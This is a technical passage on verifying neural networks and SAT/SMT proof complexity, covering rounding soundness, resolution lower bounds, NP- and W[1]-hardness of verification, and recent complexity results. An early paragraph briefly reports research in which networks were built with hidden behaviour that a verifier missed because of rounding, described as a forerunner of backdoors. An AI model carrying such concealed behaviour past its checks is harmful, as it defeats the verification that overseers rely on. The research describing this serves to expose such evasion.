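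A verifier that ignores rounding might compute an upper bound of 0 and "prove" that the output always stays below 0.4. That claim is false for the network over the real numbers, and a checker using exact arithmetic would reject the proof. Careful verifiers avoid this error by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for runs on ordinary processors.

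The property that the output is always at least 0.5 is true over the real numbers, and an exact checker would accept a proof of it, but the deployed network outputs 0. More precise arithmetic in the verifier or checker doesn't help, because the proof is about a different function from the one that runs.

Attackers can exploit these differences. In 2021, Jia and Rinard showed how to search for inputs on which a floating-point network violates a robustness guarantee from a complete verifier. The same year, a team that included Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks with hidden behaviour that a complete verifier missed because of rounding, a forerunner of the backdoors described in the introduction.

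A proof can cover the deployed arithmetic if the query describes that arithmetic. For a quantised network, the query can describe operations on machine words, and a SAT proof then applies to the deployed bits. For a floating-point network, an engineer can instead prove the property with a safety margin and separately show that rounding errors stay below this margin. In the absolute-value network, the outputs add up to at most 1 in real arithmetic, so property A's limit of 1.1 leaves a margin of 0.1. In the network with 2⁵⁴, the rounding error is as large as the output, so no useful margin exists.

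Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to violate the query's conditions by a small amount. This effectively changed the query, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. For example, a query about the absolute-value network might require y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1.00005 with x between −1 and 1. The query is unsatisfiable, but a checker that tolerated the slight excess in x would accept x = 1.00005 as a counterexample.

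Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy its conditions exactly, so x = 1.00005 no longer counts. The organisers run the network on the input in a fixed software environment and check the output. If the output misses its condition by at most 0.0001, as with x = 1, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets full points. But the organisers don't use such a borderline counterexample to penalise a tool that answered "unsatisfiable". Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the organisers' run also rounds its results.

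### The formula and the deployed system

A proof checker starts from a formula, so it can't detect a misread network file or a wrongly scaled input range. In the 2022 version of Marabou, preprocessing also ran before the proof began, so the checker could miss an error there. Engineers can partly check the formula by comparing it with the deployed network's outputs on sample inputs, but a few matches don't prove that the two always agree.

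Even a formula that matches the network exactly leaves out the rest of the system. A checked proof about a collision-avoidance network doesn't show that the sensors measure the distance correctly or that the pilot follows the advice.

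## Which unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof for a solver to find?

A solution to a formula is never longer than the list of its variables, but a refutation can be enormous. In *Proof Complexity and Its Relations to SAT-Solving*, Atserias gives an example from 2016, when Heule, Kullmann and Marek studied triples of whole numbers with a² + b² = c². The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither contains such a triple, and 7,824 bits are enough to record the split. No such split exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, and the proof of this took up 200 terabytes. The solver may have missed a much shorter proof. For some formulas, though, mathematicians have shown that every refutation a CDCL solver can produce is extremely long.

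### Proof systems

Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow published the standard definition of a proof system in 1979. A proof system is a program that takes a formula and a proposed proof and accepts or rejects the proof in time polynomial in the combined length of the two. It must accept at least one proof for every unsatisfiable formula and none for a satisfiable one.

The definition sets no limit on the length of a proof, so a table of all 2ⁿ assignments, with a violated clause for each, is a valid proof. Some proof system has polynomial-size proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas if and only if NP = coNP, which means that every problem with short, checkable evidence for "yes" also has such evidence for "no". Most researchers doubt that NP = coNP.

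*Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Buss and Nordström, 2019) defines one proof system as simulating another if the first system's smallest proofs are at most polynomially larger than the second's. Resolution simulates truth tables, but not vice versa. If a formula with 100 variables contains the clauses (x) and (not x), resolution refutes it in a single step, while its truth table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows.

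### Resolution and the running time of CDCL

*Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal, 2004) proved that for a formula with n variables, the smallest resolution refutation is at most n times as large as the smallest proof by clause learning. If every resolution refutation of a formula with 1,000 variables has at least 10¹⁵ clauses, then every CDCL run on it takes at least about 10¹² steps, however well the solver guesses and whenever it restarts. The bound doesn't cover preprocessing that goes beyond resolution, such as adding clauses to break symmetries.

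In the other direction, Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche proved in 2011 that CDCL can refute a formula in time polynomial in the size of its smallest resolution refutation. Buss and Nordström list what the proof assumes:

- The solver always guesses the right variable and value.
- It never deletes a learned clause.
- It restarts often, though no more often than real solvers do.
- Each learned clause forces a new value after the solver jumps back, as clauses from the usual learning scheme do.

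The proof follows the short refutation clause by clause. To obtain the next clause D, the solver guesses that all its literals are false, runs into a conflict, learns a clause and restarts. It may never learn D itself, but it learns clauses that have the same effect in propagation. For example, take these three:

```
(x₁ or y₁)
and (not y₁ or x₂ or y₂)
and (not y₂ or x₃)
```

If any two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are false, unit propagation makes the third true, as it would with the clause (x₁ or x₂ or x₃).

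Real solvers delete most of the clauses they learn and must guess without knowing which guesses are best. Atserias, Fichte and Thurley (2011), in *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution*, replaced the perfect guesses with sufficiently random ones. Their result is weaker because it guarantees a fast run only if the formula has a refutation in which every clause is short. According to *Limits of CDCL Learning via Merge Resolution* (2023), neither a fixed variable order nor a VSIDS-like order is enough to match resolution in general.

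Researchers also don't know whether CDCL needs restarts to match resolution. *A Simple Supercritical Tradeoff between Size and Height in Resolution* (Buss and Thapen, 2024) gives formulas that might show that it does. One family has about m² variables and a refutation of about m⁵ clauses, but any reasonably small refutation contains a chain of at least m³ steps. For large m, such a chain must resolve on the same variable many times, which seems hard for a solver that never restarts. Buss and Thapen couldn't prove that it is hard, and a simpler version of their formulas is easy for a model of CDCL without restarts.

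### Pigeons and holes

The best-known hard formula states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two in the same hole. The variable p(i, j) means that pigeon i sits in hole j:

```
(p(i,1) or p(i,2) or … or p(i,n))     for each pigeon i
(not p(i,j) or not p(k,j))            for each hole j and any two pigeons i and k
```

The pigeonhole formula encodes the false claim that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. With 20 holes, it has 420 variables and 4,221 clauses. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that the size of its shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with n.

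Ben-Sasson and Wigderson later found a simpler way to prove such bounds. The width of a clause is its number of literals. Suppose a formula has N variables and clauses of width at most w, and every refutation of it contains a clause of width at least W. They proved that every refutation then has size at least 2 to the power c(W − w)²/N, for some constant c > 0. If W is a fixed fraction of N and w stays small, this bound is exponential in N.

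The theorem gives nothing useful for the pigeonhole formula as it stands, because N is about n² and some of the original clauses already have width n. The proof therefore starts by shrinking the formula:

1. Allow each pigeon only a few holes and set all other variables to false. This turns any refutation of the full formula into one of the smaller formula that is no longer. It is possible to choose the allowed holes so that every group of fewer than r pigeons has more "private" holes than pigeons, where r is a fixed fraction of n. A private hole is one that exactly one pigeon in the group may use.
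2. Give each clause a weight, the smallest number of pigeons whose clauses imply it together with the hole clauses. An original clause has weight 0 or 1. The empty clause has weight at least r, because any smaller group of pigeons does fit. A resolution step produces a clause that weighs at most as much as its two parents together. The first clause in the refutation to reach weight r/2 therefore weighs less than r.
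3. Take a smallest group of pigeons that implies this clause, and one of the group's private holes. Without the pigeon that may use this hole, the group no longer implies the clause, so some assignment seats all the others and makes the clause false. Now put the missing pigeon into its private hole and remove any pigeon from outside the group. The whole group has seats, so the clause must be true. Only variables about this hole have changed, so the clause contains one of them.
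4. The clause thus has at least one literal for each private hole, which makes at least r/2 literals. The smaller formula has only a constant times n variables, so the theorem gives a size exponential in n.

Li, Li and Ren describe a similar strategy in *Finding Bugs in Short Proofs*, which sets some variables at random and proves many of the classic lower bounds. If each literal becomes true with probability 1/10, independently of the others, a clause with at least 200 literals remains unsatisfied with probability at most 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. Some setting therefore satisfies every such clause in a refutation that has fewer than a billion of them. If every refutation of the remaining formula still needs a clause that wide, the original formula has no refutation that small.

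Width also matters in practice. Buss and Nordström cite a proof that on formulas whose refutations need wide clauses, a solver has to learn and keep wide clauses to run fast. Deleting all long learned clauses, which seems a natural way to save time, would therefore prevent the solver from running fast on these formulas.

### Parity and random formulas

The parity formulas of Grigori Tseitin, who also devised the translation of circuits to clauses, start from a graph with one variable for each edge. Each corner of the graph requires an odd or an even number of its edges to be true. For a triangle with edges a, b and c, the conditions could be:

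```
a + b is odd
b + c is odd
a + c is odd
```

Every edge appears in two conditions, so the left sides add up to an even number. The three right sides are odd and add up to an odd number, so the conditions contradict each other. The first condition, written as clauses, is (a or b) and (not a or not b). On large, well-connected graphs with three edges at each corner, the shortest resolution refutations grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Haken's bound is weaker by this measure, because the pigeonhole formula has about n³ symbols.

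Random formulas, like these carefully designed ones, can lack short resolution refutations. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved this for random 3-CNF in 1988. At any fixed ratio of clauses to variables above the threshold near 4.26, say 10, a large random formula is almost certainly unsatisfiable, and all its resolution refutations are almost certainly exponentially large. The exponent shrinks as the ratio rises, which fits the observation that formulas near the threshold are the hardest to solve.

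### Counting and new definitions

People see at once that three pigeons don't fit into two holes, because they count. The cutting planes system can count too. Its lines are linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, and its rules allow adding lines, multiplying them by positive integers, and dividing by a common factor of the coefficients and rounding. If a, b and c stand for the three pigeons in hole 1, the clauses for that hole become:

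```
a + b             ≤ 1
a + c             ≤ 1
b + c             ≤ 1
sum               2a + 2b + 2c ≤ 3
divide and round  a + b + c    ≤ 1
```

The rounding is necessary because a = b = c = 1/2 satisfies the first three lines even though a + b + c = 3/2. The second hole gives a similar inequality, so the variables for both holes add up to at most 2. Each pigeon's clause requires its variables to add up to at least 1, so the total for three pigeons is at least 3. Combining these bounds gives the contradiction 3 ≤ 2. For n holes, the proof has size polynomial in n.

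Extended resolution keeps clauses but lets the proof define new variables. Stephen Cook used it in 1976 for a short refutation of the pigeonhole formula. For every pigeon i except the last and every hole j except the last, the proof defines:

```
q(i,j)  =  p(i,j) or (p(i,n) and p(n+1,j))
```

If n + 1 pigeons fitted into n holes, we could remove the last pigeon and move any other pigeon in the last hole to the vacated hole. The remaining n pigeons would then fit into n − 1 holes. Resolution derives the clauses of this smaller pigeonhole formula from the definitions in a polynomial number of steps. Repeating the reduction eventually puts two pigeons in one hole, which the remaining clauses contradict immediately. The whole refutation has about n⁴ steps.

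Nobody has proved that any family of formulas is hard for extended resolution. Li and colleagues note that lower bounds for Extended Frege, a system of the same strength, have remained out of reach for decades.

### Finding the short proofs

A DRAT file may contain definitions of new variables, so checkers accept proofs that use extended resolution. But solvers rely mainly on resolution, because no known rule is good in general at picking useful definitions from the infinitely many possible ones. Cutting planes solvers, when given a formula in clauses, first have to detect that many small clauses together express one linear inequality. Developers therefore add special methods for patterns they expect, such as symmetries or parity conditions.

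Finding short proofs is hard even for plain resolution. A proof system is automatable if some algorithm finds a refutation of every unsatisfiable formula in time polynomial in the combined size of the formula and its smallest refutation. Atserias and Müller proved in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (2019) that resolution is not automatable unless P = NP.

Atserias and Müller's proof turns a formula F into another formula, REF, which states that F has a refutation with a certain number of clauses. If F has a solution, REF is false, and resolution can use the solution to show this quickly. The solution satisfies the clauses of F and therefore every clause derived from them, but it can't satisfy the empty clause that ends a refutation. If F is unsatisfiable, resolution can refute REF only by proving that F has no refutation of that size. They showed that, for a suitable version of REF, this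 takes a proof of exponential size. If that version has r symbols, refuting it takes roughly r clauses when F is satisfiable and roughly 2 to the power √r when it isn't. If an algorithm always found short refutations quickly, one could therefore decide whether F is satisfiable by running it on REF for a polynomial number of steps and checking whether it finished.

This theorem, like NP-completeness, concerns the worst case. It means that, unless P = NP, no choice of heuristics can guarantee a fast run on every formula that has a short refutation.

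Later papers examined whether the method works for stronger proof systems. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (Arteche, Atserias and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that extracts a solution of F from any short resolution refutation of REF. It also shows that when the refutation is in Extended Frege, deciding from it whether F has a solution is NP-hard. The Atserias–Müller argument therefore can't show in this form that automating Extended Frege is NP-hard, although earlier work rules out automating it if RSA encryption is secure. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues, November 2026) extends this obstacle to constant-depth Frege systems, which lie between resolution and Extended Frege and whose lines are formulas with a fixed number of alternations between "and" and "or". Whether automating those systems on CNF formulas is NP-hard remains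 open.

Tree-like resolution, in which each derived clause is used only once, corresponds to DPLL without clause learning. Its refutations can be exponentially longer than those of general resolution, but they are easier to find. If N is the size of the formula plus that of its smallest tree-like refutation, a known algorithm finds a refutation in time N to the power of a constant multiple of log N. In 2025, Carenini and de Rezende argued in *On the Automatability of Tree-Like k-DNF Resolution* that a similar algorithm for a stronger tree-like system is nearly optimal. Their argument assumed a randomised form of the exponential time hypothesis. Both that form and the original were disproved in October 2026, so the argument no longer rules out a much faster algorithm.

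### SMT solvers and new atoms

*The Proof Complexity of SMT Solvers* (Robere, Kolokolova and Ganesh, 2018) extends the comparison between CDCL and resolution to SMT. In its proof system Res(T), a refutation may use resolution and any clause that is valid in the theory T, provided the clause's atoms already occur in the formula. A CDCL(T) solver with perfect guesses can match Res(T), much as CDCL matches resolution.

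This restriction on atoms is why the job with n stages, each with two routes of at most 5 minutes, needs 2ⁿ theory clauses. The stronger system Res*(T) may introduce new atoms, such as "stage k ends by minute 5k". Two theory clauses per stage are then enough:

```
if stage k starts by minute 5(k − 1) and takes the first route, it ends by minute 5k
if stage k starts by minute 5(k − 1) and takes the second route, it ends by minute 5k
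```

Resolving both clauses with "stage k takes the first or the second route" gives a clause that does not depend on the route taken. For 30 stages, the proof then uses 60 theory clauses instead of more than a billion.

New atoms can add even more power in other theories. Robere and colleagues showed that Res*(T) simulates Frege systems when T is the theory of equality with uninterpreted functions. Frege systems are the textbook proof systems for propositional logic, and they have polynomial-size proofs of the pigeonhole principle. Like extended resolution, Res*(T) leaves open how a solver should find the right atoms. MCSAT creates atoms from conflicts, but there is no general guarantee that it will find the right ones.

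A different encoding can also allow a short proof. If an engineer writes the pigeonhole conditions as sums instead of clauses, so that each pigeon's variables sum to at least 1 and each hole's to at most 1, a simplex solver refutes them with one Farkas certificate.

### Hard queries in model checking

These limits also apply to model checkers' queries, and multiplication is the clearest case. Liew (2026), in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*, considers the query that (xy)z and x(yz) differ for some n-bit words x, y and z. With standard multiplier circuits, every resolution refutation has size at least 2 to the power of a constant times the fourth root of n/log n. GPT-5.6-Sol found the main ideas and the core of the proof, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a version of the main theorems for the proof checker Lean.

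Liew finds a pigeonhole formula inside the multipliers. To compute xy, a multiplier adds one shifted copy of y for each 1 in x, column by column. Liew fixes x to a number with one 1 per pigeon and z to a number with one 1 per hole, with the 1s far apart, and leaves one bit of y free for each allowed pair of pigeon and hole. With the right spacing, each hole has a column in xy whose total is the number of pigeons in that hole, and each pigeon has a column in yz whose total is the number of holes it occupies. Liew sets all these totals to 1. One column of (xy)z then contains a 1 for each of the m holes, while the same column of x(yz) contains a 1 for each of the m + 1 pigeons, so the products differ. Any refutation of the multiplication query can therefore be turned into a refutation of a hard pigeonhole formula, and the refutation grows by at most a constant factor.

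Liew points out that the constants are too weak to support any conclusion about 64-bit words, and the result doesn't cover every multiplier design. But it does show that better heuristics alone can't make CDCL scale on this query. For xy = yx, however, Beame and Liew found resolution proofs of polynomial size. Their size grows like n⁶ log n, so doubling the word length makes them more than 64 times as large. In experiments, solvers failed to find these proofs even with substantial help.

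Solvers avoid many such queries by rewriting products into a standard order, but they fall back on bit-blasting when rewriting fails. If a query about a single step already contains two multipliers that the rewriting can't match, it is hard whether it comes from bounded model checking, k-induction or IC3.

IC3 has a further limit that would remain even if the solver answered every query instantly. The 32-bit register that flips two bits at a time needs 2³¹ clauses for its parity invariant. If a clause excludes an odd state but leaves out bit b, it also excludes the state with bit b flipped, which is even and reachable. Every clause must therefore include all 32 bits, so it excludes only one of the 2³¹ odd states. With new variables for the parity of the first two bits, the first three and so on, the invariant becomes a single short clause.

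Interpolation depends on the proof system more directly. An interpolant from a resolution refutation is about as large as the refutation, so if every interpolant for a query is huge, every refutation is too. This can fail in stronger systems, and Atserias and Müller recall a theorem by Krajíček and Pudlák that it does fail for Extended Frege if RSA encryption is secure. A model checker that switched to a proof system allowing new definitions might therefore get a short refutation from which it can't compute a usable interpolant.

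### Single paths

A path condition in symbolic execution joins its constraints with "and", which makes most path queries much easier. If the constraints are linear over the real numbers and the path is impossible, one Farkas certificate proves it. The difficulty is the number of paths, and a tool that refutes them one by one resembles DPLL because it reuses little of its work from one path to the next. Merging the paths of the counting program doesn't help a solver limited to Res(T), which still needs 2ᵏ theory clauses.

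One path can be hard too if it contains the wrong arithmetic. On machine words, this program never crashes:

```
if (x · y) · z ≠ x · (y · z):  crash
```

There is only one path to refute, and its query is the one Liew studied, except for the cut-off at the word length, which doesn't affect the bound. The solver can settle the query in this form at once by rewriting. If the program computes one of the products in a less recognizable way, the solver may have to bit-blast the query.

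These bounds don't apply to satisfiable queries, because a solver can always guess a solution early by luck. A tool that looks for crashing inputs may therefore do well on a program that no resolution-based solver could prove safe in a reasonable time.

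## How hard is neural network verification in the worst case?

We can translate any Boolean formula in CNF into a small ReLU network and a query about that network that has a solution exactly when the formula does. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve every formula quickly. This translation is the main step in the proof that verification is NP-complete, and one group of queries at VNN-COMP consists of formulas translated this way.

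### A network that checks clauses

Take the unsatisfiable formula from the introduction, with its variables renamed:

```
(x₁ or x₂)
and (not x₁ or x₂)
and (not x₂ or x₃)
and (not x₂ or not x₃)
```

The network has three inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, so "not x" has the value 1 − x. Each clause gets one ReLU unit, whose input is 1 minus the values of the clause's literals:

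```
v₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
v₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
v₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₃)
v₄ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1)
```

If every input is 0 or 1, a unit outputs 1 when its clause is violated and 0 otherwise. The network's first output is 1 − (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄), and the query requires it to be at least 1.

This isn't enough, because inputs can also be fractions. If all three inputs are 1/2, all four units output 0, although the formula has no solution. The network therefore needs a second output, which adds up this expression for each input x:

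```
1/2 − ReLU(x − 1/2) − ReLU(1/2 − x)
```

The expression is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. The query requires the second output to be at most 0, so each input must be exactly 0 or 1. The query therefore has the same solutions as the formula.

A 3-SAT formula with v variables and c clauses translates into a network with c + 2v ReLU units, all in one hidden layer. Ladner and colleagues give the same size for the networks in SAT ReLU, the competition's group of translated formulas. Verification is NP-hard because the translation takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for verification would also give one for 3-SAT.

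### Repairs to the original proof

Katz and colleagues published the first proof of NP-completeness together with Reluplex. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange accept the result but identify mistakes in both halves of the proof.

One half of the NP-completeness proof must show that verification belongs to NP, meaning that a computer can check a proposed counterexample in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it. But inputs are real numbers, and they gave no reason why some counterexample should have few enough digits to check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phase of each unit, which leaves a linear program that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A standard theorem about linear programs also limits the number of digits needed.

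The other half is the translation from 3-SAT. To exclude fractions, Katz and colleagues used this test, with a small number ε such as 0.1:

```
ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)
```

The result is at most ε for every x between 0 and 1, not only for x close to 0 or 1 as they believed, and at x = 1/2 it is 0. Setting every input to 1/2 would pass the test and satisfy any clause with at least two literals, so the network would accept nearly every formula, satisfiable or not. Katz and colleagues corrected this half in a later version of their paper. Sälzer and Lange's correction uses the distance from 1/2, like the second output above.

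The difficulty comes from the number of ReLU units. If that number is bounded by a constant, so is the number of linear programs to solve, one for each guess of the phases, and verification takes polynomial time however many inputs the network has.

### How simple can a hard network be?

Sälzer and Lange went on to look for the simplest networks that are still hard. One hidden layer and one output are enough. Their single output adds up the distance of each input from 1/2, subtracts the clause units, and must equal half the number of variables:

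```
|x₁ − 1/2| + |x₂ − 1/2| + |x₃ − 1/2| − (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) = 3/2
```

The distances add up to 3/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the clause units can only lower the total. The equation therefore holds only if the inputs satisfy the formula. For example, if all three inputs are 1, they violate the fourth clause and the total is 1/2.

Verification stays NP-hard even if every weight and constant in the network is one of three numbers: 0, a fixed positive number and a fixed negative number. It also stays NP-hard if every unit receives at most two inputs with nonzero weights. Sälzer and Lange conclude that there are probably no useful classes of networks that can be verified in polynomial time.

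### Results on translated formulas

NP-hardness doesn't make small instances slow. SAT ReLU contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. Ladner and colleagues report these results for 2026:

| Tool | Unsatisfiable, proved | Satisfiable, solved | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 |
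| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Agate | 1 | 0 | 42 |
| NNV, n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 0 |

Ten tools solved at least 49 of the satisfiable formulas, but only five proved all the unsatisfiable ones unsatisfiable. Many of the satisfiable formulas are probably easy because they have few clauses per variable.

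A CDCL solver refutes a random formula with 100 variables in a fraction of a second, so perfect scores are less impressive than they look. But they show that network verifiers can succeed despite a poor encoding. If each clause has at least two different literals, no verifier can refute a formula encoded in the network above without splitting, because the triangle relaxation allows every input to be 1/2.

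SuperSimple never splits, so its 31 proofs are surprising. The first output can reach its limit of 1 exactly, and even a tiny rounding error can push a computed bound below 1. Some of SuperSimple's proofs may therefore be correct only by luck, which would also fit its 14 wrong answers.

### Networks with few inputs

The translation needs one input for every variable, while the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs. Verifiers do well on such networks, but this does not show that having few inputs makes verification easy in the worst case.

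Verification is easier when the network has few inputs. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit divides the plane along a straight line, with the unit active on one side and inactive on the other. With 300 units, the lines create at most 45,151 regions, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of phases. The network is linear within each region, so a verifier could solve one linear program per region. With five inputs and the same 300 units, there are at most about 20 billion regions.

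*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general limit. For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units each, the time for this enumeration grows like n to the power hd, apart from a polynomial factor. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, this is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. That is far less than 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) but still infeasible.

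If d and h are fixed, the time is polynomial in n, but every extra input raises the exponent. A better algorithm might take f(d) · Nᶜ steps, where N is the length of the query, c is a constant that doesn't depend on d, and f can be any function. A problem that has such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable. The running time may grow very quickly with d, but for any given d, a larger network would increase it only moderately.

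Froese and colleagues prove that verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs d, even with one hidden layer. Suppose an algorithm could verify networks in polynomial time for each fixed d, with an exponent that doesn't depend on d. It would also give such an algorithm for finding cliques, which are sets of nodes in a graph where every two are joined by an edge, with the size of the clique in place of d. Researchers have looked for such a clique algorithm for decades without success.

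Their proof starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours and looks for a clique with one node of each colour. The network gets one input per colour, and each node gets a number as its label. With two colours, the red nodes could have the labels 1 and 2 and the blue nodes 4 and 8. Suppose the graph connects 1 with 8 and 2 with 4. For a red input r and a blue input b, the network adds up three functions, each made of narrow spikes of height 1:

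- The first has spikes at r = 1 and r = 2.
- The second has spikes at b = 4 and b = 8.
- The third has spikes at r + b = 9 and r + b = 6, the sums for the two edges.

At r = 1 and b = 8 the total is 3, so these nodes form a clique. At r = 1 and b = 4 the total is 2, because no edge has the sum 5. Each pair of labels must have a different sum. If the blue labels were 4 and 5, the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 4) would both add up to 6, and the network could not distinguish them.

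With k colours, the network has one function per colour and one per pair of colours. Its largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists and at least 1 less if it doesn't. Each spike takes three ReLU units, so the network has three units for every node and edge but only k inputs. Keeping the number of inputs so low was the hard part of the proof, since the usual translations add inputs as the problem grows.

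Froese and colleagues use a variation of the same construction to show that even approximating the largest output within any constant factor is NP-hard and W[1]-hard. The same holds for computing a network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. They note that these are worst-case results and that extra assumptions about a network's structure might make the problems easier.

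### A query that needs exponentially many splits

NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness rule out fast algorithms only if certain conjectures are true. For the method most verifiers are built around, exponential worst-case running time can be proved without any conjecture. This method relaxes each unit separately, splits on phases, and may learn clauses about phases.

The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains a unit's real behaviour, so a verifier that describes each unit by its own convex region can't get better bounds than linear programming gets from the triangles. This limit is called the convex relaxation barrier. To get past it, a verifier has to split into cases or consider several units together.

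The following query shows how many splits that can take. It is an adaptation of an example about integer programs that Robert Jeroslow published in 1974. Let n be an odd number. The network has n inputs between 0 and 1 and one unit for each, yᵢ = ReLU(2xᵢ − 1). The query is:

```
x₁ + … + xₙ = n/2
and (x₁ − y₁) + … + (xₙ − yₙ) ≤ 0
```

Each difference xᵢ − yᵢ is again the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. It is never negative, so the second line forces every input to be 0 or 1. The inputs then add up to a whole number, but n/2 is not a whole number, so the query is unsatisfiable.

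A verifier that relaxes the units doesn't detect this. The input of each unit ranges from −1 to 1, and the upper edge of its triangle gives the bound yᵢ ≤ xᵢ. Setting yᵢ = xᵢ satisfies the second line for any xᵢ, so the relaxation allows all inputs to be 1/2.

Splitting on a unit settles its input. Even in the relaxation no difference can be negative, so each must be 0. If unit i is inactive, yᵢ is 0 and therefore xᵢ is 0. If it is active, xᵢ − yᵢ equals 1 − xᵢ, so xᵢ is 1. But the split leaves the other inputs almost as free as before. With n = 5, the inputs have to add up to 2.5:

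| Phases fixed so far | Sum left for the other three inputs | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| one active, one inactive | 1.5 | each can still be anything from 0 to 1 |
| two active | 0.5 | each is at most 0.5, so all are inactive and add up to 0: conflict |
| two inactive | 2.5 | each is at least 0.5, so all are active and add up to 3: conflict |

In general, no conflict occurs until at least (n − 1)/2 units have the same phase. Before that, the sum of the remaining inputs must be at least 1.5 and at most their number minus 1.5. Each of them can still take any value from 0 to 1, so recomputing the bounds does not tighten them.

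Every clause that the verifier learns directly from a conflict therefore contains at least (n − 1)/2 phases. A clause with w phases excludes one in 2ʷ combinations of phases. The verifier refutes the query only when its clauses together exclude every combination, so it needs at least 2^((n − 1)/2) clauses. For n = 201, that is at least 2¹⁰⁰ clauses, even though the network has fewer units than an ACAS Xu network.

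Clause learning can't avoid this. A CDCL search may derive shorter clauses by resolution, but it first needs enough long ones from the theory solver. The same count applies to the cases in branch and bound, since each case has to fix at least (n − 1)/2 phases before the verifier can discard it. Splitting the input ranges doesn't help either, because wherever the verifier cuts the range of xᵢ, the new triangles force xᵢ to 0 in the lower part and 1 in the upper part, as a split on the phase would.

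### A short proof by rounding

The same query has a very short proof in the mixed-integer encoding, where pᵢ is 1 if unit i is active and 0 if it is inactive. With M = 1, the encoding contains these two lines for each unit:

```
yᵢ ≤ pᵢ
yᵢ ≤ 2xᵢ − pᵢ
```

By the second line of the query, the yᵢ add up to at least as much as the xᵢ, which is n/2. Adding the first line above over all units therefore shows that the pᵢ add up to at least n/2. Rewriting the other line as pᵢ ≤ xᵢ + (xᵢ − yᵢ) and adding it over all units shows that they add up to at most n/2. But the pᵢ are integers, so their sum must be a whole number. The solver can round the lower limit up and the upper limit down:

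```
p₁ + … + pₙ ≥ (n + 1)/2
p₁ + … + pₙ ≤ (n − 1)/2
```

These contradict each other, and the verifier has found the contradiction without splitting into cases. The same rounding step gives cutting planes a short proof of the pigeonhole principle.

The exponential bound thus depends on two assumptions. One is that the verifier relaxes each unit separately. This assumption fails if the verifier adds a cut that connects all the units, and integer programming solvers search for such cuts. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks, so it might solve this query quickly.

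The other assumption is that clauses contain only the phases of units. If the solver may also create new atoms, such as "the first i inputs add up to at most k", it can show, one input at a time, that the sum of the first i inputs never lies strictly between two neighbouring whole numbers. Each step follows from the one before because input i adds either 0 or 1. The proof needs about 2n² theory clauses, or roughly 80,000 for n = 201. As with the job in n stages, the difficulty is finding the right atoms.

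This example shows that faster hardware and better rules for choosing the next split can't make the method efficient on every small network. It doesn't show how many splits a typical network needs, and nobody would train a network like this one.

### After the exponential time hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also made the stronger claim that enumerating linear regions is "essentially optimal". Specifically, they claimed that no algorithm can replace the exponent d with something that grows more slowly than d, such as √d. This claim assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic disproved in October 2026.

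Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that decides whether a 3-SAT formula has a solution and also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input, and the proof has been formalized in Lean. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof. Cook (2026) notes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that they described the main ideas as their own but said they had used ChatGPT extensively.

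Szeider observes that every lower bound conditional on the hypothesis, or on its stronger version SETH, now depends on a false assumption. The bounds may still be true. Enumeration may still be the best method for networks with few inputs, but the argument that it is the best no longer holds.

A similar lower bound on verification time, in terms of the number of units, has also lost its support. The network for a formula has only c + 2v units, and a known lemma lets us assume that c is proportional to v. Under the hypothesis, verifying a network with n units would therefore take at least 2^(kn) time in the worst case, for some constant k > 0.

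The new algorithms don't give a faster verifier. Their running time depends on the number of Boolean variables, and translating a query about real numbers into clauses creates many variables for each unit. They are also useless at realistic sizes. OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search below a certain threshold. The threshold given in the introduction, 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, applies to a faster version in an appendix to the paper. For the version in the main text, Szeider calculated a threshold of 2^(10¹⁰) variables.

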